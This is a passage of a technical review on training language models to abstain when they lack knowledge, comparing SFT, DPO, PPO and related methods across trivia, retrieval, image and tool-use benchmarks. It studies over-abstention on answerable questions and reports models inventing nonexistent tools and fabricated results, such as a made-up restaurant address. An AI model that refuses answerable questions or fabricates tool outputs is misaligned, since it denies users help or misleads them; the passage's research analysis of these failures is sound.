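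The comparison with prompting is the clearest evidence that training improved the model's separation of known from unknown questions. DPO produced 2 points more correct answers than prompting and 9 points more abstentions on unknown questions. A general shift toward abstaining or answering couldn't produce both gains. The ranking among DPO, PPO and best-of-ten is less certain because their truthful rates are within 2.5 points of one another. The researchers report one result per method, so the table doesn't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. Best-of-ten also has to generate and score ten responses per question.

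### What DPO recovers and what it costs

To compare SFT with DPO, we also need the wrong answers, which Cheng and colleagues show in a chart of all four outcomes. The figures below are rounded, and the last three rows are calculated from the others. Without the special prompt, the untrained model hardly ever abstained.

| | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 29% | 39% |
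| Wrong answers | 40% | 6% | 12% |
| Abstentions on unknown questions | about 0% | 46% | 39% |
| Abstentions on known questions | about 0% | 19% | 10% |
| Precision on attempted questions | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| Correct minus wrong | 20 points | 23 points | 27 points |
| Correct minus three times wrong | −60 points | 11 points | 3 points |

DPO recovered about 10 points of correct answers that SFT had lost, but it also doubled the wrong answers. The two models score equally if an error loses a little under twice what a correct answer gains. SFT scores higher when the penalty is larger, so it suits a medical reference tool better, while DPO is better for a pub quiz assistant.

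This is hard to reconcile with the threshold of 1.0, because anyone who cared enough about avoiding errors to set it that high would choose the SFT model. With a penalty of 9 points, both trained models score below zero, so a model that always abstained would score higher.

The SFT and DPO models therefore differ partly in their cut-off for answering. Comparing how often each model abstains on known and unknown questions tests whether DPO also separates them better. The SFT model abstained on 84% of the unknown questions and 43% of the known ones, and the DPO model on 70% and about 22%.

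A standard method from signal detection theory turns each pair of rates into a measure of separation. It assumes that the model's readiness to answer follows one bell curve for known questions and another for unknown ones, with equal spread, and that the model abstains below some cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves is then

z(abstention rate on unknown questions) − z(abstention rate on known questions),

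where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but leaves this distance the same. It comes to about 1.2 standard deviations for SFT and 1.3 for DPO. On this measure, DPO mostly moved the cut-off toward answering and improved the separation only slightly. The bell curves are an assumption, and the rounding of the DPO figures matters for so small a gap.

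The SFT model's caution may also come partly from how it was trained. Cheng and colleagues trained it for ten epochs on examples of which more than half ended in the same sentence. Wen and colleagues describe experiments by Brahman and colleagues in which full fine-tuning led to over-refusal and loss of general abilities. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, reduced both problems. Less intensive SFT might therefore have recovered some of the correct answers without any preference pairs. Cheng and colleagues also don't report results for the model that DPO started from, which was trained with SFT on only half of the questions, so some of the recovery of correct answers could have come from the smaller amount of SFT.

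The truthful rate makes all of the trained models look better than they are to some degree, because at this threshold it gives credit for abstaining on questions that the model usually gets right. Before training, the model got about 60% of the test questions right, but only 45% counted as known. A model with a perfect truthful rate would answer 45% of the questions and withhold correct answers to another 15%. That may be worthwhile, since the model would also avoid all of the wrong answers, but the score of 100% doesn't reflect the correct answers it withheld.

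### Questions from other sources

On Natural Questions, SFT had a higher truthful rate than DPO or PPO, and relabelled SFT had the highest. Cheng and colleagues explain that preference training encourages the model to answer more questions. On a harder test, more of those extra answers are wrong.

The paper doesn't report wrong answers for this test, but its table limits how many there could be. Compared with SFT, the DPO model's rate of correct answers was 5 points higher, and its abstention rate on unknown questions was 8.4 points lower. Even if all the extra correct answers were to questions labelled unknown, wrong answers would still rise by about 3 points, and they could rise by as many as 8. DPO had a better trade-off on TriviaQA, where correct answers rose by nearly 11 points and wrong answers by 6.

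The truthful rate is a poor measure on this test, because a model that abstained on every question would score 75.4%, higher than any of the six methods. SFT's lead over DPO could come entirely from abstaining more. The labels are also noisier than on TriviaQA, because the string search agreed with human graders only a little over 80% of the time.

The next table shows the percentage of unknown questions on which each model abstained. This percentage doesn't depend on how many unknown questions each test contains.

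| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | ALCUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 54 | 55 | 92 |
| SFT | 84 | 72 | 98 |
| DPO | 70 | 61 | 98 |
| PPO | 74 | 56 | 93 |
| Best-of-ten | 74 | 63 | 98 |
| Relabelled SFT | 88 | 76 | 99 |

Prompting worked equally well on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Every trained model abstained on a smaller share of the unknown questions in Natural Questions than in TriviaQA, so part of what it had learned was specific to TriviaQA. The drop was largest for PPO, whose abstention rate on unknown questions was 20 points higher than prompting's on TriviaQA but no higher on Natural Questions, though it still gave 3 points more correct answers there. DPO kept about a third of its advantage over prompting, and SFT kept a little over half.

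Cheng and colleagues' table shows that DPO, PPO and best-of-ten beat prompting on every metric on Natural Questions. SFT and relabelled SFT both gave about 4 points fewer correct answers than prompting, so the paper's claim that the trained models beat prompting on every metric does not hold for those two methods.

ALCUNA adds little evidence of transfer, because the model already abstained on 91.7% of the questions with prompting alone. Most training methods cut the failures from about 8% to 2%, but PPO barely changed them. Every question calls for an abstention, so the test also can't measure over-abstention.

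Other researchers disagree about how well learned abstention carries over to new tasks and subjects. Wen and colleagues contrast two studies of SFT. A 2024 paper on a method called R-Tuning argues that the skill doesn't depend on the task, but in experiments by Feng and colleagues, models fine-tuned to abstain struggled to generalize across subject areas. Cheng and colleagues' results fall between the two: their trained models did abstain on new questions, but less selectively than on the kind they had trained on.

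### The effect of model size

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, each with labels made from its own answers. They used only SFT on these models, so the results don't show whether the benefit of preference training changes with model size.

| SFT on TriviaQA | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.6% | 33.9% | 57.8% |
| Abstentions on unknown questions | 46.2% | 41.4% | 22.7% |
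| Abstentions on known questions | 19.2% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Wrong answers | 6.0% | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Truthful rate | 74.8% | 75.4% | 80.5% |
| Precision on attempted questions | 83% | 82% | 87% |

The largest model had the highest truthful rate and wrongly abstained about half as often as the smallest. It gave more wrong answers because it attempted nearly twice as many questions, but a smaller share of its attempts were wrong. From 7B to 13B, little changed except the number of facts the model had learned.

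The 70B model's result may be a sign that larger models are better at telling what they know, as Cheng and colleagues infer, but they also chose that model's checkpoint differently. They kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data for the smaller models, but used the last checkpoint for the 70B model because the one with the lowest validation loss wrongly rejected many known questions. That choice would reduce over-abstention by itself.

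*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that call for an abstention. These questions have unknown answers, false premises, missing information or similar defects. Model size made almost no difference to average performance across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A larger model knows more trivia, so it can raise its truthful rate by answering more questions correctly. Knowing more facts doesn't help it notice that a question about how much medicine a dog needs leaves out the dog's weight. Cheng and colleagues had also trained their models to abstain, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues tested models as their developers released them.

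### Its own confidence, or the kind of question?

A model could learn to abstain when some internal signal indicates that it is unlikely to answer correctly, or it could learn to abstain on certain kinds of question, such as those about obscure people. Either would raise the truthful rate on TriviaQA, but the two models would behave differently when asked for an unfamiliar detail about a familiar subject. For example, Clara Schumann is well known, so a model that goes by the kind of question would answer when asked where she is buried, even if it doesn't know.

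The gap between ALCUNA and the other tests suggests that the trained models rely heavily on recognizing unfamiliar subjects. The DPO model abstained on 98% of ALCUNA's questions, which are about invented entities, but on only 61% of the unknown questions about real things that people had searched for. Unlike an invented entity, a real one may be familiar to the model in every respect except the one in the question.

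The wording of a question affects how often models hallucinate, even when the subject is invented. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that don't exist. Models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what something meant and 16.2% when asked whether it existed. They could often recognize that a term was unfamiliar but still defined it when the question presupposed that it was real. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their apparent skill at telling the two apart was general caution.

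More direct evidence comes from looking inside models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, just before each produced the first token of its response. At that point a model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token. They compared the strongest token that would begin an answer with the strongest that would begin an abstention:

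margin = highest answer logit − highest abstention logit.

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did. The measurement used 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One contains questions with no definite answer, another pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and the third has questions that require several documents, one of which may be missing.

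When an answerable and an unanswerable question were paired at random, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models leaned toward answering these despite having some information that they should abstain.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the source of the margin by attaching an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward block, the components that make up a transformer's layers. They froze the model and adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated this while pushing every gate open, and again while pushing every gate shut. The components whose gates resisted the push, a median of 5.2% of the total, mattered for the decision. Those that promoted answering tended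 to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the lean toward an answer.

Removing the abstention-promoting components made models answer more often but hardly affected how well the margin ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones. Removing the answer-promoting components worsened that ranking much more than removing the same number of random components did. So the answer-promoting components seem to carry most of the information about answerability, while the abstention-promoting ones seem to make models more cautious in general.

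Amplifying the abstention components by up to three times reduced wrongful answering from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Amplifying the answering components did the reverse, as one would expect from moving a cut-off between answering and abstaining. SFT and DPO differ in much the same way on TriviaQA, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't study models before and after abstention training, so the similarity doesn't show that the two effects have the same cause.

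They also trained a small network to decide when to abstain, using the separate contributions of these components as input. Across the ten models, its decisions were right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and it cut wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. A network given the same number of random components did no better than the margin. On two datasets the network hadn't been trained on, accuracy rose by less, about 7 points, but it rose for every model. The models therefore contain information about when to abstain that isn't fully reflected in their responses, and preference training needs this kind of signal.

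*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They registered internally that a problem had no solution but often failed to abstain.

Neither result shows whether a model trained on preference pairs uses its own confidence to decide when to abstain. In both experiments, the unanswerable questions were unanswerable for every model, so the models could be responding to something about the questions or their documents. Nguyen and colleagues state that they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, the case the Schumann pairs address. They also cite earlier research on circuits that recognize familiar entities and cause hallucinations when they activate wrongly, which would explain why a model can answer a question about a well-known name without knowing the detail asked for.

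Cheng and colleagues' labels depend on the model, and models trained on another model's labels did worse, which is some evidence that the models use a signal of their own knowledge. A stronger test would use one kind of question about equally famous people, such as where well-known composers are buried, and check whether the trained model abstains on the questions it got wrong before training. Two models with different gaps in their knowledge should then abstain on different composers.

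### Where current models stand

The Llama 2 experiments are two years old, and newer models are far better at abstaining on at least one test. That test, AA-Omniscience, is a set of difficult factual questions from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Its index runs from −100 to 100 and is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero.

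When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored "only slightly above 0" (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Only four of 40 models had a positive score, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The highest score reached 33 in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' results page, *All evaluations*, and 44 in early September, when Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first. By early October, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 54.

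Some of this progress comes from models knowing more and some from their abstaining more, and the published figures let us roughly separate the two. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index of only 20, so it must have got about 37% of the questions wrong and abstained on only 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led the index with 33 points, got at most 56% right and at most 23% wrong. In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% right, about 22% wrong and 10% abstained. Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher overall with at most 66% right, so it got at most 12% wrong and abstained on at least 22%.

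The most knowledgeable model still guessed on about two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. If each error lost 3 points, Claude Fable 5.1 would score 2, barely better than always abstaining, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 30.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which it calculates over the questions a model did not get right. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can't know the answers to many expert questions, so it probably achieves this rate by abstaining on nearly all the others.

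In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B knew about equally much, and both gave responses that matched the facts 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, almost entirely because Llama abstained more often. Some newer models were so cautious that they left many questions unanswered, with GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declining about half.

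The rise in the AA-Omniscience index is evidence that models can be made to abstain more selectively. But none of these scores shows whether PPO, DPO or another method produced the behaviour, because a developer could get the same result from preference pairs, a direct reward for abstaining or an instruction in the system prompt.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared released versions of Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1, after each stage of its general training. SFT and then DPO tended to increase abstention on questions that called for it, except those with missing context, where SFT sharply reduced it. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention again. This drop follows from the threshold formula if abstaining earns no more than an error.

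Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in two models trained to reason. These models abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer was definite. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the drop may not apply to current reasoning models. The researchers focus on how often models abstain when they should, because they found that wrongful abstention was generally rare. They identified abstentions with an automatic judge that was right 88% of the time.

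The newest comparison, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026), shows that current models differ widely. It gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included an option to abstain, and every model answered each version three times.

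When the correct answer was available, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did. Two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, three Claude models between 36% and 49%, and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which each rose by about 11 points.

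Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as an error when the correct option is present. This overstates over-abstention, because a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain even if the answer is listed. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

GPT-6 Astra abstained often and had the best overall score of the eight models. Its published figures imply that when the correct option was available, it chose that option about 34% of the time and a wrong one only about 3% of the time, so it was very accurate when it answered. If it had recognized the correct answer each time, it should have abstained on most of those questions once that answer was removed. Instead, with the correct answer removed, it chose a wrong option about 26% of the time. Its abstentions seem to depend more on the question than on whether any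 of the options is right.

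## How do the pairs change when the model has documents, images or tools?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages related to the question and puts them in the prompt, so the model can answer from the passages or from what it learned in training. A model that doesn't remember where Clara Schumann is buried should still answer "Bonn" if a passage says so. Sampling the model without documents would label that question unknown, and training on that label would teach the model to ignore the passage.

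*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into four groups, according to whether the answer is available from the model's memory, the passages, both or neither. The model should abstain only on questions in the last group.

### Four groups of questions

Sun and colleagues started from models that other researchers had fine-tuned on a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages, so that poor search results wouldn't mislead them. Every example in that kind of training ends in an answer, so the models learn to answer even when all the passages are useless. Two of the three models never abstained on the test questions, even when the prompt included an example of abstaining.

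The researchers counted an answer as known from memory only if all ten responses sampled without passages were correct, the same threshold of 1.0 that Cheng and colleagues used. They then asked GPT-4o whether the three retrieved passages contained or directly implied the answer. On 100 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time, compared with 76% for a search for the answer's text. Such a search can wrongly count a passage that mentions Bonn as a stop on a concert tour when the question is about a grave.

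The table shows the pairs for each group. The shares are calculated from the 16,955 questions in the three test sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions), sorted for Llama 2 7B.

| Answer available from | Share | Example | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and passages | 15.5% | Husband, with a passage about the marriage | True answer | Abstention |
| Memory only | 7.2% | Husband, with passages about her concerts | True answer | Abstention; wrong answer given with the passages |
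| Passages only | 43.6% | Grave, with a passage about the cemetery | True answer | Abstention; wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer given without them |
| Neither | 33.6% | Grave, with passages about her years in Frankfurt | Abstention | Wrong answer given with the passages; wrong answer given without them; true answer |

The model itself generates the wrong answers, which target different faults. If it can name Clara Schumann's husband from memory but names another musician after reading about her concerts, the pair trains it to rely on its memory over an irrelevant passage. If it answers "Frankfurt" although a passage places the grave in Bonn, the pair trains it to use the passage. Rejecting the answer it gives without passages directly weakens the false memory. Abstention is a rejected response in all three answerable groups, which discourages the model from abstaining whenever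 only one of its two sources, memory or passages, fails.

### What the training achieved

Sun and colleagues count a response as right if it correctly answers an answerable question or abstains on a "neither" question. Overall accuracy is the share of responses that are right. Abstention recall is the share of "neither" questions on which the model abstains, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that are on "neither" questions. Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

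For Llama 2 7B, overall accuracy rose from 46.2% to 64.1% and abstention F1 from 0 to 63.3%, while the share of answerable questions that the model answered correctly fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. The published figures allow a fuller breakdown, in percentages of all test questions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| Abstentions on "neither" questions | 0 | 22.2 |
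| Abstentions on answerable questions | 0 | 13.8 |
| All other answers | 53.8 | 22.1 |

The model's correct answers fell by about 4 points, and its other answers, most of them presumably wrong, fell by about 32 points. It also abstained on about a fifth of the answerable questions. Much of this may not be over-abstention, because "answerable" means only that the information was available, and the model had been getting 30% of these questions wrong.

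The other two models improved by similar amounts, with overall accuracy rising from 51.6% to 64.8% for Llama 2 13B and from 46.1% to 65.5% for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B also answered more of the answerable questions correctly. The skill carried over less well to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The 7B model, trained on the original three datasets, rose from 26.7% to 48.8% overall accuracy on HotpotQA, where abstaining on every question would have scored about 40%. The share of answerable questions it answered correctly fell from 44.3% to 30.4%.

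### Three losses and the share of abstentions

The training objective is

total loss = DPO loss + SFT loss on the chosen response + 0.5 × classification loss.

For the classification loss, a small added output layer predicts which of the four groups the question belongs to, and the loss is −log of the probability that layer gives the correct group. Learning to recognize the group is meant to help the model decide whether to answer. The next table shows the results of removing each loss or changing the labels.

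| Version (Llama 2 7B) | Overall accuracy | Answerable questions correct | Abstention recall | Abstention F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| No DPO loss | 52.4% | 38.8% | 78.6% | 55.7% |
| No SFT loss | 37.1% | 54.6% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| No classification loss | 63.1% | 63.5% | 62.4% | 62.6% |
| No "neither" pairs | 48.2% | 73.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Labels from passages alone | 58.9% | 49.4% | 77.3% | 64.1% |
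| Labels from memory alone | 45.8% | 32.6% | 71.1% | 58.0% |

The classification loss added only a point. Without DPO, the model became too cautious, like Cheng and colleagues' SFT model. Without the SFT loss, it hardly abstained and did worse than before any training.

That failure is much more severe than the lost template in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, probably because Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on abstentions, whereas Sun and colleagues started with a model that had learned to always answer. The SFT loss replaces the missing first stage, which may be why Sun and colleagues gave it a weight of 1.0, a hundred times the weight that worked best for Cheng and colleagues. *ERA* (2026), a later method for models with documents, also combines DPO with an SFT loss.

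SFT can get fairly close to the full result without DPO. A model fine-tuned on the chosen responses and then shown three worked examples in the prompt reached 59.7% overall accuracy and answered 63.1% of the answerable questions correctly. DPO scores about 4 points higher than this simpler method and 18 points higher than the untrained model.

The share of training examples from the "neither" group had a larger effect than most of the changes to the method:

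| Share of "neither" examples | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 48.2% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 64.1% | 51.1% |
| Answerable questions correct | 73.2% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 63.7% | 43.4% |
| Abstention recall | 0.2% | 31.9% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Abstention precision | 100% | 81.2% | 79.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |

A developer can use this share to set the model's caution. At 50%, the model abstained on 43% of the "neither" questions and answered as many answerable questions correctly as before training. Raising the share to 70% made the model abstain more but give fewer correct answers. At 90%, nearly all the additional abstentions were on answerable questions. Someone who minds missing answers more than wrong ones might prefer the 50% model despite its lower overall accuracy.

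Sun and colleagues describe a dataset of 10,000 pairs, but the headline figures match their run with 5,000. The run with 10,000 reached only 56.2% overall accuracy. They also mention no separate validation set for choosing the size and the share, so the headline result may be somewhat inflated.

### Ranking the truth below "I don't know"

The most debatable pairs are those that reject the correct answer. If the model doesn't know where Clara Schumann is buried and the passages cover only her years in Frankfurt, one pair ranks abstaining above the correct answer, "Bonn". Usually, a correct answer ranks above an abstention. Sun and colleagues defend the reversal by arguing that a correct answer without supporting evidence may encourage speculation.

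This has some merit, because a model with no information about the grave could reach "Bonn" only by guessing, and the same habit would produce a wrong city for the next composer. Making "Bonn" the chosen response would clearly be worse, but a developer could also leave the true answer out of the pairs. This would change little for a model that lacks the fact, since it hardly ever says "Bonn".

The pairs matter most when the model gets the answer right only some of the time, and the threshold of 1.0 puts many such questions in the "neither" group. The example model gives the right year for Clara Schumann's death six times out of ten. If the passages don't mention her death, the method trains the model to prefer abstaining over answering "1896", even though that is correct and is the model's most frequent answer. The method would do the same if the model were right nine times out of ten. GPT-4o's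 labelling errors are another risk, because if it misses an answer in the passages, the pair trains the model against a fact in its prompt. *ERA* reduces such damage by limiting how strongly the model updates on ambiguous search results.

The evaluation doesn't reveal this drawback because it counts a correct answer to a "neither" question as a failure. No ablation removes only the true answers from the rejected responses, so the ablations don't isolate their effect either. The closest one removes the model's wrong answers from the pairs, which, according to the paper's description, leaves the true answer as the only rejected response in the "neither" group. That model still abstained on 38.5% of those questions, and 80.6% of its abstentions were proper. So a model can learn to abstain with the disputed pairs, but it might have done just as well without them.

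A stricter principle would justify the reversal. According to *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026), a model's own knowledge may help it interpret the documents but "does not by itself license an answer". This is sensible for a legal research tool, whose users need to check the source of every claim. But Sun and colleagues can't rely on this principle, because their method rewards answers from memory in the "memory only" group. Their rules treat an answer without a source as good if the model gave it ten times out of ten, but as worse than abstaining if the model gave it nine times.

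### When only the documents count

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) apply the stricter principle consistently in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. Their method, Trust-Align, treats a question as answerable only if the documents support at least one of the claims in the reference answer. If the model could answer from its own knowledge that Clara Schumann married Robert Schumann, but the documents don't contain that fact, the chosen response is a refusal. They acknowledge that in many applications a model is expected to use its own knowledge too, and restrict their claim to settings where every statement must come from a document.

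The researchers began with about 10,000 questions and combined them with different mixes of relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 prompts. To make a question unanswerable, they paired it with documents that resembled the relevant ones but didn't contain the answer. GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers by joining the reference claims and adding citations. The rejected responses came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which made mistakes on about 40,000 prompts, including 13,067 answers where it should have refused and 8,786 refusals where it should have answered. The researchers kept the more serious half of these mistakes, leaving about 19,000 pairs for DPO.

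The labels depend on the documents, not on what a model has memorized, so the same pairs can train any model. Song and colleagues used the method on nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Without unanswerable prompts in training, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B answered every question in ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. With them, Llama 2 7B answered 65% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 56%, close to the 64% that the documents could support.

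DPO beat SFT on the researchers' overall trust score in 26 of 27 comparisons, but that score combines answer correctness, citation quality and whether the model answered and refused the right questions. On that last part, DPO won only 17 comparisons. Its most consistent advantage was in citations, so the overall score is weak evidence that DPO teaches abstention better than SFT does.

The documents-only rule lowers accuracy when users would accept answers from memory. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two Trust-Align models on a benchmark that accepts such answers. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 22.7%, compared with 49.1% for the Qwen2.5 model it was trained from. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 24.5% and 57.9%. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning for abstention makes models attempt fewer questions without improving the trade-off between answering and abstaining.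 This comparison disadvantages Trust-Align because the benchmark penalizes the behaviour that the training was meant to produce, but it does show how much accuracy a developer can lose by choosing the wrong rule for the application.

Sun and colleagues' test of passage-only labels, in the ablation table above, shows a smaller loss. Correct answers to "memory only" questions fell from 68.9% to 43.4%, as expected, but that small group accounts for only about a fifth of the correct answers lost. Most of the loss came from questions that the passages did answer, so the passage-only model was also more cautious in general. Some of the benefit that Sun and colleagues attribute to the four groups may therefore come from a better balance between answering and abstaining.

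### Images the model can see but not identify

A model that answers questions about images can fail because the picture is blurred or because the model doesn't recognize what the picture clearly shows. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Trust-Align, study the second problem in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*. For example, a model might name the wrong engineer for a bridge shown in a sharp photograph, and a better photograph wouldn't correct that error.

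The Visual-Idk dataset draws on InfoSeek, a set of image questions about specific and often obscure things. Another vision model, Qwen2.5-VL, first removed questions that had unclear images or imprecise answers, or that needed no outside knowledge, so that a wrong answer was more likely to reflect missing knowledge. The labelling and pair construction largely followed Cheng and colleagues' method for text, but with a knowledge threshold of 0.7 and, for unknown questions, the model's most confident wrong answer as the rejected response. The dataset has 20,000 training and 3,000 test examples, about 60% of them known.

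The models were LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. After SFT, the researchers compared DPO with two relatives that need no reference model. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) directly raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's while keeping the model close to the chosen responses. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds to the SFT loss a multiple of

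−log σ(log(odds of chosen / odds of rejected)),

where the odds of a response with probability p are p/(1 − p).

The table shows the 7B model's correct answers, then its abstentions on unknown questions, both as percentages of all test questions. The truthful rate is their sum. In the prompted version, the model received two worked examples and an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate.

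| Method | No prompt: correct / abstained | Truthful rate | Prompted: correct / abstained | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8 / 1.8 | 47.6 | 45.5 / 12.4 | 57.9 |
| SFT | 34.4 / 32.7 | 67.1 | 27.6 / 36.8 | 64.4 |
| DPO | 51.9 / 5.5 | 57.4 | 45.3 / 17.8 | 63.1 |
| CPO | 44.4 / 13.9 | 58.3 | 42.8 / 24.5 | 67.3 |
| ORPO | 45.9 / 14.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 / 26.5 | 66.5 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 57.9% to 67.3%, comes from CPO with the prompt. Without the prompt, SFT had the highest truthful rate for both model sizes, although the paper's text lists ORPO as highest for the 7B model. SFT taught the model to abstain, but correct answers fell by 11 points without the prompt and 18 with it. With CPO, they fell by 1 and 3 points. Song and colleagues don't report over-abstention separately, but CPO's smaller loss of correct answers indicates that preference training greatly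 reduced it.

DPO overcorrected and made the model answer too often. Abstention on the unknown questions fell from 82%, the SFT model's rate without a prompt, to 14%. One possible reason is that about 60% of the pairs favoured answering, and DPO can turn a modest majority into nearly uniform behaviour if the model can't tell known questions from unknown ones. A larger share of unknown questions might have preserved more of the abstentions, but the study didn't vary that share.

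The trained models also improved on ScienceQA, a set of science questions they hadn't trained on. With a prompt, ORPO raised abstentions on unknown questions from 25.8% to 35.7% of the test and lowered correct answers from 30.3% to 28.1%. ORPO made the refusal sentence more likely on both known and unknown questions, and the gap between them grew only from 0.08 to 0.13 nats per token. These probability measurements are modest evidence that the model has learned its own boundaries, though Song and colleagues say they prove it.

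### Tools that aren't there

An assistant with tools can look up the time, check a bank balance or search a timetable by sending a request to another program. If it doesn't have the tool it needs, it should say so, but models often invent a tool and report made-up results. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked for a restaurant's address. It claimed to have used a tool that didn't exist, and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville.

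Yin and colleagues wrote requests for 296 tools and removed the requests that a model could answer from memory. The test had two versions, one with no tools and one with only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The honest response was always to admit that the right tool was missing. A language model judged whether each response contained an invented or misused tool. The researchers separately measured ordinary tool use as the average reward on tasks where the right tools were available.

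One study applied DPO to ReCall-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning and then call tools. When the necessary tool was missing, the model admitted this in the chosen response and invented the tool and its output in the rejected one. When the tool was available, the model called it correctly in the chosen response and needlessly refused in the rejected one.

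| Model | Invented or misused tools: none provided | Invented or misused tools: irrelevant one provided | Ordinary tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool training without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool training with reasoning (ReCall-7B) | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B with an instruction not to invent tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
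| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction barely helped. DPO reversed about 62% of the increase in invented tools from the earlier training, but it also removed nearly half of the improvement in ordinary tool use. The resulting model is still better than the original Qwen model at using tools, but worse at reporting that it has none.

One DPO run on one model can't establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing these hallucinations unavoidably makes the model less useful. A single average reward doesn't show whether the model lost reward by refusing needlessly, which a different mix of pairs could correct, or by getting worse at calling tools, which a different mix could not correct.

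### How the labels differ

In all these settings, researchers combine pairs that reward abstaining with pairs that penalize it when an answer or action is possible. The settings differ in what researchers must check before labeling an example.

| Setting | What must be available | How researchers check | Label depends on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, with memory allowed | The fact, in memory or in the passages | Sample without passages; judge the passages | Yes |
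| Documents only | The fact, in the documents | Compare the documents with the reference answer | No |
| Images | A clear image and the fact in memory | Filter the images; sample the model | Yes |
| Tools | The right tool | Read the list of tools | No |

With documents or tools, the same question can appear in two training pairs with opposite chosen responses. For a question about where a composer is buried, the chosen response is "Bonn" when a passage describes the cemetery and an abstention when the passages cover only the years in Frankfurt. Because the question is identical, the model has to use the passages to learn both responses and can't rely on treating questions about composers' graves as hard. With memory alone, repeating a question doesn't change the model's stored information, so researchers have to find the contrast between different questions, where it is harder to rule out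 a shortcut based on topic or fame.

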